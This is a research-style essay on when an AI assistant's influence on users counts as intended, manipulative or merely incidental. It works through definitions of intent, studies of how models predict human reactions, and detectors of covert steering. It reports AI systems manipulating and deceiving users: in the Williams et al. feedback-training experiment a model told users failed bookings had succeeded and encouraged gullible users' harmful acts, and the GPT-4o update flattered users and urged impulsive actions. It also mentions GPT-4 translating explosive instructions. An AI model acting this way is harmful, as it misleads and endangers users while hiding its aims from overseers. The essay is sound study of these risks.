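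Under this definition, the system that rewards staying intends to affect both the quality of its reply and her chance of staying in her job. If every reply matched A on both, all three would score 16, and the system would have no reason to prefer A. If the replies matched A only on her chance of staying, B would score 15, and if they matched it only on quality, B would score 14.5, so the system would still prefer A to B. For the system that scores quality alone, matching A's quality is enough to make the replies equal. Her resignation isn't in the smallest set, so it remains a side effect.

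This result holds only if the modeller treats quality as an outcome. If quality is a feature of the text, the modeller can't fix it separately from the reply, and the definition again fails to identify the system's aim. The definition also doesn't measure how much an aim matters. If the system gave her chance of staying a weight of 1 instead of 10, staying would still count as intended, although quality would matter far more to the choice.

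To intend a *particular* outcome, the agent must also consider it possible and prefer it to the other possible values of the same variable. A surgeon who removes part of a patient's lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death, even if the patient dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that "intends" sounds odd when success is unlikely, since we would say that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win, not that they intend to.

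The verdict can also depend on the reference set. Suppose we compare C, the reply of the system that rewards resignation, only with silence, which has quality 0 and a 0.4 chance of resignation. Silence scores 4, and would score only 6 if her chance of resigning were fixed at 0.6, well below C's 13. Silence matches C only if the quality of the advice is fixed as well. So compared with silence, the system intends both to give advice and to make her resign, while compared with A and B it intends only the resignation. Both verdicts are reasonable, since each comparison addresses a different question.

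The choice of variables matters even more. In Thomson's looping trolley case, the bystander intends the man's death if the model has a single variable for the trolley hitting him and his death, but intends only the collision if the model has separate variables for them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using a single variable when the agent can't imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him. This is Harman's answer to the problem of closeness, and it shares the drawback that drawing a finer distinction could turn an intended death into a side effect.

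They define blameworthiness separately from intention. When all the replies take the system the same effort, its degree of blame for a bad outcome is the probability of that outcome given the reply it sent, minus the probability given the best alternative. If resigning would be bad for the planning officer, the degree of blame for sending C is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, whether or not the system wanted her to resign. If the better reply would have taken more effort, the degree goes down. The measure can also cover effects that were foreseeable but not foreseen, if one uses the probabilities that the agent *should* have had, as with a doctor who didn't read the warnings about a drug.

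### What a court might count as intent

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) bases its definitions on criminal law instead of utility functions. Under its definition of direct intent, an agent intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause the result, and aimed at it. The aim may be explicit or implicit. An implicit aim requires only that the agent had another action that it expected to be less likely to cause the result.

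The explicit version works for the system that rewards staying, because someone can read the aim in its score. The implicit version is much too broad for advice. The system that scores only quality sends A, after which the planning officer has a 70% chance of staying. It could have sent B or C, and she would then have been less likely to stay. By Ashton's definition, the system directly intends her to stay, even though its score included nothing about her job.

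Ashton considers whether the implicit version is too strong and replies that it reflects what courts do. If someone knowingly fires a loaded gun at a person's head, a court needn't look for further evidence of what he was aiming at. This reasoning is persuasive for guns because there are few innocent reasons to fire one at someone's head, but an assistant could have many innocent reasons to begin a reply about resigning by discussing the person's savings. Ashton also has in mind using the implicit version as a filter to stop a machine from choosing actions likely to cause harm. An overly broad filter may be acceptable for that purpose, though Ashton notes that a car with a strict enough one might never leave the garage.

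The law can also treat a foreseen effect as intended when it is nearly certain, which lawyers call oblique intent. In a companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton adds this to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. He doesn't want the passengers to die, and by the fixed-effect test he doesn't intend their deaths. Under Ashton's addition, an agent that intends one result obliquely intends a side effect if its probability is above a high threshold, given either the action or the success of the agent's plan. The second condition covers a bomb with a 1.5% chance of exploding, because the passengers will probably live but are almost certain to die if the plan works.

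For a system that aims at the planning officer's resignation, the loss of her salary would be obliquely intended. The overall chance that she loses it is only 60%, but she is sure to lose it if she resigns. For the system that scores quality alone and sends A, her resignation has a 30% chance, far too low for oblique intent. Applying the rule requires knowing how likely the side effect is, but not how the system scores it. The rule is therefore easier to apply, but it no longer distinguishes what the system was trying to do from what it knew would happen.

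### Testing behaviour without seeing the score

Ward and colleagues build on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition and correct what they see as two mistakes in it. Their example is a recommender system that scores a point whenever a user watches a show. Some users fall asleep with the app running, which gives the system a high score without it doing anything. The older definition implies that the system intends the best outcome it considers possible, which is that users fall asleep. It also implies that the system doesn't intend the viewing it brings about with addictive shows.

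They therefore fix outcomes only in particular circumstances, and again look for the smallest set that removes the reason for acting. An agent can then intentionally cause an outcome only where it believes its choice makes a difference. Suppose that, of 100 users like the planning officer, 30 would resign after any of the three replies, 40 would stay after any of them, 15 would resign after B or C but not A, and 15 would resign only after C. If a system that rewards resignation sends C, 60 users will resign. The system can have intentionally caused at most 30 of those resignations, because the other 30 users would have resigned whatever it wrote.

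Ward and colleagues' definition based on beliefs requires knowledge of the system's beliefs and utility function, so they add a behavioural version. An observer fixes an outcome in the system's environment and checks whether the system then acts differently. They prove that the two versions give the same answer if the system always acts optimally after such changes and departs from the alternative only when that earns it a strictly higher score.

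They first apply the behavioural version to CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. In earlier experiments, researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for successful behaviour. One agent trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the far right, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it hadn't intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course for a coin in front of it, which they take as evidence that it intended to get the coin. They acknowledge that they should also have checked combinations of outcomes, but say this was infeasible. For the agent that ignored the coin, the experiment therefore shows only that getting it wasn't a sufficient reason for running right, and a second aim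 could stay hidden, as it did in the system that rewards staying.

They then tried the test on OpenAI's GPT-4, treating a change to the prompt as a way of fixing an outcome:

- A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the message added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, provided he wasn't allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that it had intended to get him to seek help.
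- They instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It dropped hints about a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana, and carried on when the user mentioned an apple instead.
- They asked it to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused.

In the explosive case, a naive reading of the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make C-4, because it stopped helping once he knew how. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions as a recipe for C-4 until the user named it, or the new sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. The examples are individual conversations, so they show how one could apply the test, but not how often it gives the right answer.

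The planning officer's case has the same difficulty. A tester could hold the effect constant by adding to her message that she handed in her notice this morning. An assistant might then leave out the Mondays and talk about her savings. But even an assistant with no interest in whether she resigned should change its reply, because someone who has just resigned needs different advice from someone who is still deciding.

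It might work better to swap the predictions, as in the earlier test of whether influence is chosen. Suppose the system now believes that she has a 0.6 chance of resigning after A and a 0.3 chance after C. The system that scores quality alone still sends A. The one that rewards resignation switches from C to A, which now scores 15. The one that rewards staying switches from A to C, which scores 14 against 13 for A and 13.5 for B. Swapping therefore reveals the aim that the simple test missed. It can still miss a weak preference, because a system that added only 1 times her chance of staying would send A both before and after the swap. A tester also has to get the assistant to believe the swapped predictions without suggesting that it should act on them.

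### Intention and manipulation

Carroll and colleagues (2023) proposed that a system manipulates someone when it behaves "as if" it had an incentive to change them, and does so intentionally and covertly. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) explains the parts of this definition. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training. It has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects an objective, even if it doesn't think like a human. It is covert to the extent that the person is unaware of how it is trying to change what they believe, want or do.

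Suppose training rewarded an assistant for keeping users in their jobs, and it opens its answer with the planning officer's savings for that reason without telling her. Under this definition, it manipulates her even if staying is good for her, because the definition doesn't require harm. If it told her that it hoped she would stay and had put her savings first to persuade her, its aim would be the same but no longer covert. The system that scores quality alone doesn't manipulate her, because it isn't trying to change her decision.

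Ward and colleagues complain that it is unclear exactly what acting "as if" pursuing an incentive means. Their behavioural test gives one answer: the system changes what it does once the change in the person is guaranteed. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) avoids the question by using a definition that leaves out intention and depends on how the person responds, for example on whether they have adopted a faulty mental state. The paper's reason is that developers would want to know about such behaviour even if it benefits the person. Developers can use that definition to look for harmful effects, but not to tell whether the system intended them.

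### Programming the doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect needs a verdict about intention before anyone can apply it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote a version of it in formal logic, so that a program could check whether an action complies. The action has to meet five conditions:

1. It isn't forbidden.
2. Its total benefit, after subtracting the harm, is greater than a chosen threshold.
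3. The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects aren't a means to the good ones.
5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather not be in a situation where it has to act.

The program covers only the first four. The fifth requires reasoning about what the agent would have preferred in other circumstances, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left for later work.

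Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the program on two trolley problems in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. The agent can save them by switching the trolley onto a track with one person on it, or by pushing one person in front of it. The program approved the switch but rejected the push, which failed only the condition that the bad effect must not be a means to the good one. To check that condition, the program removes all its information about the things involved in the bad effect and tests whether the good effect still follows. The switch still saves the two people if no one is on the side track, but the push can't save them if there is no one to push. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call this definition of a means "far from perfect".

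The program did the logic in seconds, after the programmers had made the moral decisions. They set the value of each death at −1 and the threshold at 0.5. They also told the program that the agent ought to save the two people, from which it deduced that the agent intended to save them. To use it for the planning officer, someone would have to say how bad it is to lose a salary, how good it is to work as an illustrator, and which replies are forbidden. They would also have to decide how far ahead to look, since resigning may seem a mistake after six months and a success after five years. The program cannot handle uncertainty, so it couldn't use her 60% chance of resigning.

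It also requires the system's intentions as an input. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one violates the doctrine because it has learned to like killing dogs. They argue that one can't always infer intentions from utilities, because most people would love to win a million dollars but don't intend to, since they know it is out of reach. This is a good objection to treating every high-utility outcome as intended, but it is weaker against Ward and colleagues, who count only outcomes that the agent believes it can affect.

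### Applying the tests to language models

Nobody can look up a language model's utility function as one can in the job example. Even a system trained on an explicit reward may not calculate the effects of its actions when it runs. Ashton points out that some reinforcement learning programs have mastered games without explicitly predicting the results of their moves. For such a system, we may have to apply the fixed-effect test to the training and ask whether training would have favored the same replies if the effect on users had made no difference to the reward.

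Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 adapts to new instructions well enough for their behavioural test to be roughly appropriate, though they concede it is unclear how far language models fit the theory. A model can also answer the same message differently on different runs, so a single change in its reply could be due to chance. A tester would have to send each version of the planning officer's message many times and compare how often the reply opens with Mondays.

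Asking the model what it intends would be quicker than testing it. Ward and colleagues had GPT-4 write out its reasoning in a version of the banana game where the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first, which matched what it then did. But Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that when nobody can inspect a system's workings, asking about its intentions relies on the system to report them honestly. A model could write that it mentioned Mondays because the planning officer had brought them up, even though it would have left them out if it hadn't expected her to resign. Stated reasons are useful for deciding which effects to test, but they can't replace the test.

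The reply alone may show even less. "You've said that you dread every Monday" could support a woman who has asked for help sticking to a decision, or push one who is still undecided. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* suggests that making someone feel guilty about a plan may not be manipulative if the plan is seriously immoral.

In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) investigated whether software can detect covert steering from a model's replies. They defined ten kinds of "hidden intention", including emotional manipulation and undisclosed advertising, and set up two small language models to produce replies with and without them. Simple classifiers did badly on topics they hadn't trained on, and often flagged harmless replies that shared words or style with manipulative ones. Using language models as judges didn't solve the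 problem, even with larger models or ones that reason before answering. The term "hidden intention" is misleading, because it covers patterns such as excessive caution and insecure code, which a model can produce without aiming at anything. But detectors that struggle to find these patterns will have even more trouble identifying any aims behind them.

Srivastav and colleagues also warn that false alarms can far outnumber correct detections in an audit when steering is rare. Suppose that 1 reply in 1,000 steers the user, and that a detector catches 90% of those replies but wrongly flags 5% of the others. In 100,000 replies, it would catch 90 of the 100 that steer and flag 4,995 that don't, so an auditor would have to read about 55 wrongly flagged replies for every one that steers.

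## How well can assistants predict how a user will respond?

The planning officer's chances of resigning (30%, 45% and 60%) are invented, and a real assistant might have no idea how she would react to each reply. It might instead know how people in general react, for example that more of them quit after reading about their dread of Mondays than after reading about their savings. It might know how a type of person reacts, such as public employees with less than a year's savings. Or it might know how this woman will react, based on everything she has written.

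The argument that every reply is a choice of effect depends on $P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{reply}, \text{user})$ differing between replies for her in particular. The assistant can estimate this without knowing anything special about her. If it knows only that the Mondays reply makes people in general more likely to resign, its best guess is that the reply would make her more likely to resign too. Knowing her better would sharpen that guess and might reverse it.

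The argument requires predicting how the effects of different replies would differ. A model could use users' savings and moods to predict very accurately which of them will resign, without being able to predict whether its replies affect that decision.

### People in general

Social scientists measure such differences by randomly assigning people to see different messages, so one can test a model by asking it to forecast the results. In a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments with 105,165 participants. Its forecasts of 476 effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results (1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none), and human forecasters did no better.

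*Nature* published a later version in 2026. In a commentary, Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology points out that GPT-4 was good at ranking treatments but estimated effects about twice as large as the real ones. If an assistant made the same mistake about the planning officer, the real gap between the savings reply and the Mondays reply would be about 15 points, not 30. The assistant would still be right about which reply influences people more. The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to put people off COVID vaccines. Bickley warns that a model that refuses to write such posts could still help someone choose the most effective ones.

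A model may predict the results of old experiments accurately because it has already read them. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, reported 78% accuracy on 276 experiments from well-known economics papers, which a model is likely to have seen. Their system was less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, dealt with this by using studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. Each model was given the researchers' preregistered plan and had no web access. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers that had appeared since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much an outcome varies between people), compared with 0.082 for predicting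 the average effect from the other papers. Astra's mean squared error, which gives large misses the most weight, was 0.021, a little over half the error from predicting that no treatment has any effect.

Astra's forecasts also exaggerated effects less than GPT-4's had, although the two models were tested on different experiments, so the comparison is rough. For each one-unit increase in Astra's forecast, the real effect was 0.86 units larger on average. The models in Vivalt's study also estimated their uncertainty fairly well. Their 80% ranges contained the result about 80% of the time.

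Other researchers have trained models directly on what people did in experiments. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, used 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies it was not trained on, their best model matched the spread of human answers 26% better than the model they started from and 13% better than GPT-4o. Binz and colleagues (2025) made a bolder claim about Centaur, their own model and the best known of this kind, writing that it could "predict and simulate human behavior in any experiment expressible in language". According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), this claim has drawn pointed criticism, and researchers still disagree about what exactly such models predict.

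Even a perfect forecast of a message's average effect may be little help in predicting how one person will respond. Suppose a message lowers people's commitment to their jobs by 0.2 standard deviations, and commitment follows a bell curve. If you pick at random one person who read the message and one who didn't, the reader will be less committed than the non-reader only about 56% of the time.

### From a type of person to one person

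Researchers try to predict individuals' responses with "digital twins", language models that answer questions as a particular person would. In the best-known early work, Park and colleagues based the twins on two-hour interviews. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that, because people don't answer a survey the same way twice, Park's team divided each twin's accuracy by how well the person reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The twins scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. Twins built only from demographics scored 0.74, so demographic information accounted for most of the accuracy.

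*Twin-2K-500* (2025) reported a similar ratio, about 0.88, for digital twins of more than 2,000 people who had answered over 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies and compared their answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes, including whether they would share an article or apply for a job. This was a much harder test because the material was often new.

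| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy measures how close the twin's answer was to the person's, as a share of the scale. If someone answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the twin scored 0.833. Random answers scored 0.629 on this measure, and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, so the twins' 0.748 is less impressive than it looks. The correlation is more informative because it measures whether the people whose twins gave higher answers also gave higher answers themselves. A correlation of 0.197 means the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation between people.

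Park's team found a much higher correlation, but Peng and colleagues note that Park's team calculated it across questions for each person. A twin can do well on that measure by predicting which statements nearly everyone agrees with more than others, even if it captures nothing distinctive about the person.

These results count against the idea that an assistant could learn from a long file on the planning officer how she differs from other people like her, but they don't settle it. Newer models may make better use of such a file, and an assistant often has more relevant information than a personality test provides. The officer, for example, has just told it how she feels about her job. Most of this research also tests whether a twin gives the right answer, not whether it predicts how much a message would change the person's answer.

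### One user and one reply

Researchers can't observe the same person reacting to two different replies to the same message, so they can confirm a predicted difference between the replies' effects only by comparing groups of similar users.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), four models predicted how much people's views had changed after a given conversation with an AI. Their predictions had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the real changes, well above chance. However, the changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, and even at a correlation of 0.46, the best possible correction would leave errors with a standard deviation of about 20. Two of the models also tended to overestimate how much people's views would change. All four did worst on conversations that were personalised but had a benign aim, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.34, and ordinary advice probably resembles these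 conversations more than it resembles open manipulation.

The models also worked from the conversation itself, so they could use the person's responses along the way. An assistant choosing its next reply doesn't have that evidence yet.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) suggests that an assistant might misjudge what will change a user's mind. It uses an online forum where people post an opinion and then confirm whether a reply has changed their mind. Models agreed with people about the strongest signs of a persuasive reply, but they gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signals of credibility. They were also harder to persuade when asked to judge as an observer instead of playing the poster. An assistant with these biases could underestimate how much its remark about Mondays would affect the planning officer.

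A user's response may also depend more on the fit between the person and the message than on either alone. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) cites a 2017 study of speed dating in which the largest part of people's attraction was specific to the pair, and questionnaires completed before the dates couldn't predict that part. The effects of advice may be easier to predict than romantic attraction, but an assistant that knows a user's traits still might not be able to predict which sentence will have a lasting effect on her.

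Assistants can also be trained to predict reactions as they work. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to draft a reply, write out the user's likely response, and revise the draft if it expected the user to be dissatisfied. The user saw only the final version. To train the predictions, the researchers also needed to know how the user would have reacted to the discarded drafts. They could find out by prompting the user, which was another language model.

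Each prediction received a score from 0 to 100 based on how many words it shared with the user's actual reply. The assistant trained to predict replies scored 43.8 on coding tasks, 35.8 on writing and 19.7 on mathematics. A version that received the same rewards for doing the tasks well, but no training in prediction, scored 12.8, 15.8 and 14.0. So, at least for this model, learning to help users didn't by itself teach it to predict their replies very well.

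These scores may not carry over to human users. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that conversations with the best simulated user were 28.2% behind real ones on naturalness. Real people also bring up things that no simulator's instructions mention. Predicting that a user will complain about a missing function is also much easier than predicting whether she will leave her job.

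### What a developer can foresee across many users

A developer can foresee some effects on users without being able to predict how any one user will react. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to believe something false, adopt a value judgement that isn't really theirs, or act against their own values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from none to severe. The researchers worked from these ratings and from summaries designed to protect users' privacy.

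About 1 in 1,300 of the conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot. About 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

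The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Users had apparently adopted a distorted belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

Such rates let a developer predict totals. If the first rate holds and conversations are independent of one another, the next 100,000 should include about 76 with severe potential for distorting reality, with a 95% chance that the number falls between about 59 and 93. Although a conversation picked at random has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being among them, the developer can predict better than chance which ones will be, because the risk mostly rose with how vulnerable users were, how attached they had become to Claude, and how much they depended on it or treated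 it as an authority.

The ratings are uncertain. The researchers report that over 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but there are only four levels, so "moderate" counts as agreeing with "severe". A bigger limitation is that the study doesn't compare the effects of different replies. It shows where the danger is concentrated, but not how many users would have kept a false belief if Claude had challenged it. To find out, a developer would have to randomly assign similar users different styles of reply and compare the results. Anthropic or a competitor could do this with users who ask whether to resign, and would then know which style leads to more resignations, whether or not the assistant could have predicted it.

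### Predicting when asked and predicting while replying

Researchers obtained most of the accuracy figures above by asking models for predictions. When the planning officer asks whether she should resign, the assistant may answer without predicting how she will respond. An effect that it could have predicted if asked would then be foreseeable but not foreseen, unless its developer had predicted it.

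Systems like the one Zeng and colleagues built include prediction as an explicit step. For ordinary assistants, the evidence is indirect. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had 11 openly available models answer a question and then continue the conversation as the user. If a model can predict to some degree what its answer will lead to, it should write a plausible reaction. Most of the models almost never wrote one when they always chose the most likely next word. The Qwen3.5 models often repeated the original question instead of reacting to the answer, even though the largest of them solved 96.8% of a set of school mathematics problems.

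The models produced more real reactions when they could choose less likely words. One mid-sized Qwen3.5 model went from 0% to 22% on the mathematics problems. So some models seem to have the ability but not use it by default. Still, this is a weak test of what happens during an ordinary reply, because the models had finished answering before they took on the user's role, and a model might anticipate a reaction without being good at writing one.

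A more direct approach is to examine the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. Researchers can train a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates a fact about the user, such as age group, from these numbers. In 2024 one team reported probes that recovered users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a Llama model's activations with accuracies of 0.91 to 0.98. But *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that simple statistics about the words and letters in the users' messages predicted these attributes almost as well without a language model. A probe may therefore succeed because the activations record what the user wrote, even if the model has drawn no conclusion about her.

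Holmov and colleagues tested whether they could change a model's beliefs about its user as well as read them. They used about 58,000 texts, a mix of real conversations and prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. For each text, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as gender, education and trust in AI. They treated the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers as its beliefs, whether or not those beliefs were true.

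They then ran two copies of the same model. The first read the text but not the questions. The researchers took its activations $h$ at the end of the text and compressed them into a list of 128 numbers, $v = Ah$. They added these to the activations $h'$ of the second copy, which saw only a question and not the text:

$$\tilde{h}' = h' + Bv.$$

They left both copies unchanged and trained only the conversions $A$ and $B$ to make the second copy's answers match the original beliefs as closely as possible. The second copy never received the text, so any information about this user in its answers had to come from the 128 numbers.

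Probes could read the model's beliefs from these numbers nearly as well as from the full activations. To change a belief, the researchers shifted the numbers from the average for one kind of user towards the average for another, such as from male to female. In one Llama model this changed 78% of the answers, compared with 21% when they used the full activations and 13% for a shift in a random direction. The edits were not very precise, since on average 37% of answers about other attributes changed too. The shifts also affected what the model wrote when it wasn't asked about the user, such as which film it recommended.

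This is good evidence that a model can form a picture of its user without being asked, because the first copy never saw the questions. The model may also not mention that picture. Holmov and colleagues cite research in which leading models changed their behaviour based on who they inferred the user was, but rarely said so.

However, the 13 attributes describe users, not their reactions. A model could represent the planning officer as anxious and well educated without predicting that she will resign if it mentions Mondays. Researchers could adapt the method to look for such predictions. They could ask a model how likely she is to resign after each reply, then test whether they can read the same answers from its activations before it starts writing to her, when nobody has asked. If they can, the model may be predicting effects that do not appear in its written reasoning.

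## Does better prediction turn incidental influence into chosen influence?

Better prediction doesn't by itself turn incidental influence into chosen influence. Suppose the assistant's developer learns that users like the planning officer resign more often after reading about their Mondays. The developer loses the excuse that nobody could have known, but this knowledge doesn't make her resignation the reason for the reply. Similarly, a surgeon who learns the death rate of an operation doesn't start operating in order to kill people.

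Better prediction also makes it possible to choose replies by their effects on people. Her resignation becomes chosen influence only if something, such as the assistant's reasoning or its training, actually chooses replies on that basis.

### Unused predictions, explicit reasoning and training

An assistant might make a prediction without using it, like Grill's park designer with the Zen garden. Its activations might encode a prediction that the planning officer will probably resign, while its reply opens with her Mondays only because she mentioned them. Its influence on her decision would then be incidental. To confirm this, a researcher would have to change the prediction inside the model and find that the reply stayed the same. The reply might change, since a model's film recommendations changed when Holmov and colleagues edited its beliefs about its user.

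A prediction can also enter the assistant's explicit reasoning, as when the model that Zeng and colleagues trained revises a draft that it predicts will disappoint the user. The predicted reaction explains the revision, so the influence is chosen. Such influence may be welcome, as when a tutor rewrites an explanation that would have confused a pupil. But an assistant can also use a model of the user without predicting how its response will affect them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs a model to extract the user's key personality traits from a stored memory and base its response on them. A model could follow that instruction by writing more gently to an anxious person, without predicting how the gentleness will affect them.

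Training can select replies by their effects even if the assistant predicts nothing when it replies. If a developer rewards replies that users rate highly, the model will learn to write whatever tends to get high ratings. Similarly, a salesman who copies his successful colleagues may exploit customers' fears without noticing why the pitch works. The users' reactions still explain the model's reply because they explain why training reinforced that way of writing, so influence can be chosen even if nobody foresaw it.

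### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this kind of training, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play its users and rate its replies. After each round, they trained it towards the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated ones, repeating this until the ratings stopped rising.

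They tried four settings, and the model learned to behave badly in all of them:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted to do something harmful, such as drinking or stealing, and gave high ratings for encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- In a booking service, users couldn't see that the booking tool had failed, and disliked hearing about errors. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip.
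- Other users asked whether to try something risky, such as gambling. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
- When users asked political questions, the model learned to agree with even the most extreme views.

In these runs every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. So Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into a "gameable" group, who gave high ratings for harmful encouragement, and a larger group who preferred sound advice. The model saw background notes on each user. These described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the therapist, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while advising everyone else properly. It still did so when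 the notes didn't call the gameable users gullible.

Suppose a reply scores +1 if it is the kind the user likes and −1 if it isn't, and 200 of 10,000 users are gameable. A model that can't tell users apart does best by giving everyone sound advice, for an average score of 0.96. Now suppose it can identify 90% of gameable users but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 180 gameable users and 490 others, so only 27% of the flagged group is gameable, and encouraging the whole group would lower the average. If it wrongly flags only 1% of the others, the group contains 180 gameable users and 98 others, so about 65% are gameable and encouraging them all raises the average. Training then favours harmful replies because prediction has become more accurate, even though the users and their ratings haven't changed.

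Williams and colleagues took a model trained with 10% gameable users and had it write out its reasoning before replying, which it hadn't done in training. It almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, and was often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning) and caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its reply. Someone who read only the reasoning might be misled into thinking that the model had misjudged what was good for the user, and miss that ratings had shaped its behaviour.

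Common safeguards didn't reliably help. Mixing in safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often reduced the problem, but in the booking service it led the model to switch from lying to discouraging people from booking. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% gameable users. That isn't surprising, since the trained model behaved well unless the user was gameable.

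The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it happens in real products. The users were simulated, the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and Williams and colleagues admit that the gambling setup was unrealistic. Google's Gemma 2 models also behaved worse after the training, so the results weren't peculiar to one model.

A reply can please a gameable user without looking harmful. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) analysed which features of a reply earned high ratings from simulated gameable users. Users who wanted encouragement gave lower ratings to replies that hedged or deflected, but they liked replies that asked questions. Training could have favoured even the reply that asks the planning officer what she would need to see by next summer, because people enjoy being asked.

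### The GPT-4o update

Something similar seems to have happened with ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

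OpenAI first blamed the update's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and didn't estimate how much each change had contributed.

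Users' reactions also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. The small number who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and sided with the users. It later said this was the wrong call.

The company said it hadn't intended these effects, which is plausible, but some were probably chosen in this report's sense. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about a reply soon after reading it. If training favoured replies that made people feel supported, that feeling was chosen influence. But if the planning officer gave a thumbs-up and resigned three days later, her resignation would be a side effect, however predictable, because it came too late to affect the rating. In the gambling setup by Williams and colleagues, users acted before they finished rating the conversation,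 so training could select for the action itself.

This complicates one of OpenAI's remedies, which was to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people come to regret, but it would also let training select replies based on what happens to users weeks later, including whether they quit their jobs.

### Do replies change with the user's traits?

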